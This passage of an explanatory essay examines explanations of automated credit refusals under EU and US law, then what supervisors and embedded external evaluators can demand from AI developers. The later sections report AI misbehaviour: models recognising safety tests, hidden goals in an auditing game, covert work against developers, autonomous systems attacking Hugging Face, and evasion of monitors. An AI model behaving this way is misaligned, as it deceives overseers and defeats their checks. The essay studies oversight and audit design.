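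Scale matters too, because lenders that share a network wrongly refuse the same people, though this is not quite the reason critics usually give. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court also rules over millions, and that greater impact calls for a stricter standard whoever decides. But the 1,000 officers handled as many applications as the network, so the number of applications does not distinguish them. If each officer wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and officers err independently, three officers in a row will refuse only 0.1% of good applicants, or 1,000 in a million. If three lenders use the same network, all three will refuse the same 10%, or 100,000 in a million. Real officers share many prejudices, so the true gap is smaller, but a standard based on the stakes of each decision would not account for it.

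### False reasons, and how to catch them

People and machines can both give false reasons for their decisions, but investigators have to detect them in different ways. A loan officer cannot decide the same application twice without remembering the first time, so an investigator has to compare many decisions to find out whether the officer favours one group. If the officer approves about half of all applications, and the approval rates of two equally qualified groups differ by two percentage points, the investigator needs about 10,000 applications from each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At 5,000 applications a year, the officer would take four years to decide that many, and may have changed by then. If a neural network makes the decisions, the investigator can change one fact in each of 20,000 applications, run them all again in an afternoon, and see exactly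 which results change.

The ease of checking a network's stated reasons seems a better ground for treating machines differently than any claim that people are transparent. Both sides of the dispute agree that decisions should be as transparent as reasonable effort can make them. A lender that sends out a network's reasons unchecked therefore has less excuse than one that takes a loan officer's word. Asking for the check is not a double standard, since both explanations have to be faithful and only the available evidence differs. The same reasoning does not support demanding a full account of the network's inner design, which nobody can yet provide with any amount of effort.

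The experiments on people are also a reason to check people more. If shoppers cannot tell that an item's position influenced their choice, a lender should not rely on a loan officer's assurance that an applicant's name had no influence. The lender can remove the name from the file, which works whether or not the officer is aware of the bias. Removing the name is less dependable with a network, which may be able to infer much of the same information from the postcode, job and payment history.

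## What a person affected by a decision can be told

The EU and the United States both require lenders to explain refusals, even if a machine made the decision, but neither requires an account of a network's inner design. Lenders must give reasons, as people expect a loan officer to do, but those reasons must also match what the system actually did.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

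Academics argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. The leading answer is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

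Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency argued that the logic was a trade secret, but it lost in court in 2019. It then told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought she already had enough information. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

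An expert appointed by a Viennese court proposed that CK receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The agency would also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what she was given.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty.

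A formula alone is not enough, because the information is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, and they can't do that if they don't understand the reasons. The GDPR also requires information to be concise and in plain language, so the Court ruled out a description of every step. It suggested that the Viennese court might accept a counterfactual, which is a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the one used in the decision.

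The Viennese court asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true, but the Court's answer does not include this condition. Another part of Article 15 lets her see her data and check it for mistakes, but she has no comparable way to check the logic.

The Court held that a company can't decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

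The phone operator turned CK down, but the agency's score still counted as an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had held, in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a person. A lender whose staff give real weight to other evidence may still fall outside the rule. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap. SmarterArticles reports that since 20 November 2026 it has given borrowers a right to an explanation, and to a review by a person, whenever automated processing of their data is merely "involved" in assessing their credit.

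### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. Under Article 86, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person can ask for an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit assessment. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters less for loans than for human-led decisions in other fields, such as hiring.

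It is unclear when the right took effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed rules, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments leave other dates unchanged. The text therefore suggests that the right has applied since August 2026.

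However, the postponed rules include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The lender could also cite another amended article, under which the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a lender that installed a model in 2026 and never changed its design avoid Article 86 for years. Until a court settles the matter, a refused borrower can rely more safely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

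### Refusal notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score.

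Lenders usually give these reasons as reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of residence". The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

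The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to models that nobody can interpret. It stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed a clear warning about how the bureau would apply Regulation B, but it didn't change the regulation itself. Lenders must still follow it, and it still has no exception for complex models.

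The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to tell applicants when they rely on information from outside their own files and the application. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct it.

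### One refused loan, explained three ways

A small network can show what different explanations would give a refused borrower. It uses income in thousands of pounds, the number of missed payments on the credit record, and years at the current address. It has one hidden neuron:

h = ReLU(2 × missed payments − years at address)

score = income − 5·h

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant earns £45,000, has two missed payments on record and has lived at the same address for a year. So h = 4 − 1 = 3, the score is 45 − 15 = 30, and the lender refuses the application. One of the missed payments belongs to a previous tenant, but neither the lender nor the applicant knows this.

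**Reason codes.** The US commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either from people who only just passed or from all applicants. This suits a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately. The network has no separate points for missed payments and address, because h combines them. The lender could use Shapley values instead, with one typical person standing for each group:

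| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who just passed (£40,000, none missed, 5 years) | +5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| An average applicant (£50,000, one missed, 4 years) | −5 | −5 | −10 |

In the first comparison, income counts in the applicant's favour and the other two factors contribute equally to the refusal. In the second, with the same network and applicant, income becomes a reason for refusal and the address becomes the most important one. But both lists mention missed payments, so either could lead the applicant to check the credit record and find the error. With one missed payment instead of two, h is 1 and the score is 40, which is enough.

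**A counterfactual.** The lender could tell the applicant that any one of these changes would have led to approval:

- an income of £55,000
- one missed payment instead of two
- three years at the same address

Unlike the reason codes, these statements give the applicant something to aim for. A lender that mentioned only the first would be telling the truth, but the applicant might spend years trying to earn more when a letter to the credit agency would have been enough. Each statement assumes everything else stays the same. If the applicant moved to another city for a job paying £55,000, the years at the address would fall to zero, h would rise to 4 and the score would be only 35.

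Someone who traced the computation would find the neuron h and could explain in plain words that missed payments count against you only if there is more than one for every two years at your address. Another person with the same income and two missed payments, but four years at one address, would lose no points and get the loan. The applicant could then object that the rule punishes people for moving. The reason codes list both factors but don't show that the effect of missed payments depends on time at the address.

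| | Correct an error | Change the outcome | Contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | Indicate which records to check | Name factors but set no target | Help dispute facts, but not the rule |
| Counterfactual | Helps only if it mentions the wrong fact | Sets a target, if other facts stay the same | Shows that a fact was decisive |
| Traced mechanism | Shows what a wrong fact did to the score | Lets the person work out many routes | Reveals the rule |

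An applicant who wants to correct an error mainly needs to see the data, which both the GDPR and the Colorado law allow. The trace is most useful for contesting the decision, but it is also what lenders are least able to supply. This network has one hidden neuron, while a real credit network may have thousands. It would still be much smaller than the language models that researchers struggle to trace, but it might not contain a rule that anyone could state in a sentence.

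Even a perfect trace would not show whether the rule discriminates, for example against recent immigrants, because that depends on its results across many applications.

### Whether post-hoc explanations can meet the duties

Both legal systems require explanations to be faithful. In the EU, an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", and in the US it must give the factors "actually considered or scored". Post-hoc methods can disagree about the same decision or miss what drove it, so a lender can't meet either standard just by sending out whatever explanation its software produces.

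A counterfactual is easier to check, because the lender can rerun the model with the changed details. The Court of Justice said that this kind of information could be enough for a case like CK's, though it left the decision to the Viennese court. A counterfactual may not describe a "principle", however. The three in the loan example are all true, but an applicant could not easily work out from them how the model combines missed payments and time at an address.

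Reason codes are harder to defend. The US commentary allows more than one method of choosing them, so it evidently allows some disagreement. That is reasonable for a scorecard, where both comparisons start from the same points. With a network, there may be no single answer to which reason was the principal one. According to an endnote in the withdrawn circular, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

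A regulator could turn that endnote into a test that lenders have to run before sending a refusal. It would fix a set of reference values, such as those of the typical person who just passed, and require three results:

1. If all the listed factors change to their reference values, the model approves the application.
2. If any one unlisted factor changes to its reference value, the model still refuses.
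3. If any one listed factor changes to its reference value, the score rises.

In the loan example, a notice that listed missed payments and length of residence would pass. A notice that listed only missed payments would fail the second test, because five years at the address would also have led to approval. A notice that listed all three factors would fail the third test, because changing the income to £40,000 lowers the score. The regulator has to choose the reference values, because a lender could pick the ones that produced the reasons most convenient for it.

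The test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so nobody has to interpret the network. The lender would have to keep a copy of every version of the model it used. The regulator could then run the test on 300 randomly chosen notices. If all 300 passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the lender's notices would fail. A comparison this simple might have exposed the problem in CK's case, where the score in the explanation contradicted the score that led to the refusal.

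The test would miss some faults. Two unlisted factors might reverse the decision only when they change together, and trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Mixing the reference values with the applicant's own may also produce an unrealistic profile. A lender that used a readable model, as Rudin recommends, could take the reasons directly from it and would hardly need the test.

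SmarterArticles describes another criticism, from three researchers in Germany, that popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. They are right that an explanation of a model can't reveal that an applicant would have repaid, because the model doesn't contain that information. But an explanation can help when a decision is wrong because the lender had false data, as with the previous tenant's missed payment.

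### Explanations that reassure without informing

An explanation can also do harm if it satisfies people without teaching them anything. The "equal weighting" in CK's case sounds fair but explains almost nothing about why she was judged a bad risk. If most people accept such statements, a right to an explanation may do more to shield companies from complaints than to protect customers from mistakes.

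Some experiments support this worry. Ostinelli and colleagues found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, and people in the photocopier experiment let someone go ahead of them for an empty reason. But the empty reason worked when the person had five pages to copy and not when they had twenty, which suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, and a refused loan matters more than a short wait. People can also feel they understand a decision without giving up a justified complaint about it. These studies therefore show how reassurance could arise, but not how many borrowers miss out on a loan because of it.

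The withdrawn circular quotes US court rulings that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This would make explanations valuable even when applicants barely read them, but it depends on someone at the lender having to look at the true reason. If software picks four phrases and prints them without anyone looking, the lender can send many notices without learning anything about its own model.

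Regulators could test whether notices inform people, much as Mayne and colleagues tested language models' explanations. They could show volunteers a refused application, with and without the notice, and ask which of several altered versions the lender would approve and how confident they were in their answers. A notice that raised confidence but not accuracy would be reassuring people without informing them, and the regulator could require the lender to rewrite it.

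## What a supervisor can ask to see inside a model

A supervisor has to judge a whole system, while a refusal notice explains only one decision to one person. Supervisors include company safety teams, government officials and outside assessors, and they can ask a developer for anything from a written report to a full account of the model's design. The table lists six possible demands, from shallowest to deepest, with an assessment of each for today's leading language models.

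| Demand | Can the developer meet it now? | Can an outsider check it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of training, tests and safeguards | Yes | Only by seeing the records behind it | Staff time |
| Results of fixed behavioural tests | Yes | Yes, by rerunning them on the same version | Mostly computing power |
| Open-ended querying by outsiders | Yes | Yes, by repeating the queries | Weeks of specialist work |
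| Inside access for assessors | Yes, with security measures | Assessors can, but the public sees only what they may publish | Months of specialist work |
| A mechanistic account of a named behaviour | Sometimes | Partly, by repeating the interventions | Hours or days when it works |
| A full account of the design | No | No | Unknown |

### Reports, tests and questions

A report is easy to produce, but outsiders need the underlying evidence to check it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had made the results less reliable. Some of METR's confidence came from the fact that the public had already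 been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

A company's public report can be less informative than its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

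Fixed tests are easier to check because anyone with the same version of the model can repeat them, but they can still mislead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also said that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one with a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A supervisor who asks only for the model's scores may therefore learn little about the product people use.

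Outsiders can learn more if they choose their own questions. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams assessed GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and cyberattack. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this kind of access. Querying works on any model and carries less risk than deeper access. It also produces evidence of how the system would behave in practice, though this evidence is weaker if the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

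Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, although companies may use a model internally long before that. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

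### The case for inside access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. They recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and activations, calculate gradients and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and internal test results.

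One argument for letting an auditor see inside a model is efficiency. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of an image's 1,000 pixels would most change a network's answer if it were slightly brighter. With queries alone, the auditor needs 1,001 runs, one for the original image and one for each altered pixel. With gradients, the auditor can get all 1,000 answers from one forward run and one backward run. An auditor searching for inputs that make a model misbehave repeats this kind of calculation many times, so the saving affects how much of the search the auditor can complete.

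Inside access also lets auditors study the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, someone who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Auditors can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability its developer suppressed comes back.

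Gradients alone would not reveal every fault, such as the extra neuron h3. An auditor could find h3 by reading the weights, but nobody can read all the weights of a large model. The training data may be a better place to look. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed to find the hidden goal was the one with neither the weights nor the data.

One objection is that giving more people access to a model's weights creates more ways for the weights to leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Developers can also provide secure rooms and make auditors sign confidentiality agreements. These measures answer most of the objection, but they make it harder for other scientists to repeat the work because, as Solaiman noted, reproducing a test may require the weights.

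Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators who publish their conclusions, which the public has to trust without seeing all the evidence.

A third objection is that interpretability is immature. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help agents predict a model's behaviour, and an audit with poor tools may falsely reassure people. This is a good reason not to require a mechanistic account of everything a model does. But auditors can use gradients and retraining without understanding the model's mechanisms, so it is a weak reason to refuse them access to the model's internals.

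### Assessors inside companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. The two companies have carried out their promises differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR such access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, using internal tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

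METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what employee-like access can produce. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. So even such access need not involve reading a model's neurons, and company records are better evidence for a question about the speed of research.

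Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Redaction on this scale can be avoided, as it was in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

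OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and for Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

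| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
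| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | One report, with redactions and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Analysis of model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Goodfire's work comes closest to a mechanistic account, but its main audience is OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a supervisor who needs independent evidence should not count it as an external audit.

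Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Governments could copy this last arrangement, because an official body can read evidence that would be unsafe to publish.

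In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope of the assessments. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

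Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with ties as close as some of these might have to withdraw from an audit.

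Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. The point about independence is also serious, though METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence of its independence. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

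### What current rules require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The developer has to document matters such as the system's accuracy, its limits and the human oversight it needs in instructions for the organisation that uses it. A bank could interpret a credit score correctly without knowing how the network computed it. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duty now starts in December 2027.

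The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. Under its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, developers of the most capable models should run up-to-date evaluations and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators. Evaluators should have enough access to do their work, which may include access to a model's internals, but the code does not require anyone to explain the model's mechanisms.

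The AI Act also lets officials request access to a model's internals when there is a reason, but does not make such access routine. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. Where an outside body has to certify a high-risk system, Annex VII lets that body examine the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

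American state laws rely mainly on documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects whistleblowers, who may be best placed to expose such statements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

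Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and add a check on what developers report. An auditor may want to examine a model's internals, but the audit requirement does not in itself oblige a developer to produce evidence from weights or activations.

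In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The value of each audit will depend on what the company lets the auditor see.

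Bank supervisors have long dealt with opaque models. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks to have people who did not build a model examine whether its design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. A neural network's predictions can match what happened, but reviewers have trouble judging whether its design is sound when nobody knows what the design is.

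In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, note that post-hoc explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better if banks manage the risks in other ways, such as close monitoring and human oversight. When banks calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex models or set a minimum below which these models cannot reduce the requirement.

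None of these rules sets a general requirement to explain how a model's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour as a condition of using it. The EU's rules go furthest, because they give some officials a way to get access to the model itself.

### A mechanistic method in banking

Two quantitative analysts at Barclays, Tatsat and Shater, nevertheless propose using mechanistic interpretability to identify and locate changes in the mechanisms of language models used in finance (*Beyond the black box*, 2026). They discuss their monitoring method in Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026).

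A model update is a good place to start. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' complaints, and the supplier retrains it. Accuracy stays at 95%, but the new version marks fewer fraud complaints as urgent. The bank could run both versions on the same 500 complaints and find the neurons whose activations changed most. If copying the old activations of three of these neurons into the new version restored the old decisions, the bank would have a possible cause to investigate. Its testers could then write new complaints that activate those neurons and see whether the fault recurs.

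Explaining what an update changed is much easier than explaining the whole model, because the bank can compare the new version with the old one and has a particular behaviour in mind. But a bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so the supplier would have to run the comparison or offer the kind of access Casper and colleagues recommend, which lets outsiders inspect a model without being able to copy it. A supervisor should also ask for the method to be tested on updates with known faults, since it may find some change between two versions but miss the one that matters.

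### When a demand is reasonable

A supervisor's demand is reasonable if it serves a stated purpose, the developer can meet it, and someone other than the developer can check the answer. Many demands fail one of these conditions. A full account of a language model's design would serve a purpose, but nobody can supply it. A model's own explanation of its decisions is easy to supply, but a supervisor can't tell by reading it whether it is true. AI agents could label every neuron in a model and other agents could test the labels, but a supervisor could not judge from hundreds of thousands of labels whether the model is safe to use.

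Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to state the purpose. The developer makes specific safety claims, and assessors try to verify or falsify them. For example, a developer might claim that its model's good behaviour in safety tests does not depend on recognising the tests. A supervisor could ask for three things:

1. The rate of misbehaviour in the ordinary tests.
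2. The rate after researchers suppress the model's internal representation of being tested.
3. The rate after they make an equally large but random change to its activations.

Rates of 0%, 8% and 0% would cast doubt on the claim, because random damage would not explain the increase. Three equal rates would be weaker evidence, since the researchers might have failed to suppress the model's recognition of the tests. Anthropic has already run an experiment of the second kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so large developers can meet the demand. Assessors with inside access can check the result by repeating the experiment with their own tests.

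A supervisor can reasonably ask for access to a model's internals when a claim depends on them, because the developer can provide that access securely and the assessors can report what they were unable to see. For a claim about staffing or the speed of research, the supervisor doesn't need the weights and should ask for the records instead.

If a supervisor may demand only what a developer is able to provide, then the less a company understands its model, the less anyone can reasonably ask of it, and the company has little reason to learn more. The House of Lords committee that Zerilli and colleagues criticised would instead have kept unexplained systems out of important decisions. On this view, developers bear the consequences when science cannot yet explain their systems, just as aircraft makers would not get an airliner licensed merely by explaining as much of it as they could.

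The committee's standard was too broad, since the explanation it wanted is often unnecessary. But the principle behind it is sound when the missing evidence is necessary. A regulator should not fine a company for failing to supply evidence that nobody can supply. The regulator can still refuse permission to use the system, because without that evidence it doesn't know whether the system is safe enough.

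How much a missing answer matters depends on how the model will be used. Suppose a hospital network's staff make 3,000 serious errors in sorting 100,000 patients, and a model would make 2,000. Using the model would prevent 1,000 errors, but if it had a hidden fault, it would harm 20,000 patients before anyone noticed. If every harm counts equally, the benefit outweighs the risk only when the chance of such a fault is below 1,000/20,000, or 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 audited models, a model that passed had a 2.4% chance of a hidden goal if the audit detected 90% of hidden goals, and about 15% if it detected 30%. If faults are as likely as those hidden goals, the hospital network should use the model in the first case but not in the second. The decision therefore depends on what share of naturally arising faults the audit detects, which researchers do not yet know.

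The hospital can also monitor the model closely, which reduces its need for that knowledge. If monitoring would stop the fault after 4,000 patients, the limit rises from 5% to 25%, and the model is worth using even with the weaker audit. The bank supervisors are interested in monitoring and human oversight for the same reason. This reasoning fails where the harm is irreversible or the model could evade the monitor. In those cases, a supervisor who lacks the necessary evidence should refuse to approve the model.

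A developer that is refused permission to release a model can still use it internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the most severe risks may arise. Supervisors therefore also need access during training and internal use. Under its current terms, Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can report its findings only to OpenAI and the board's safety committee.
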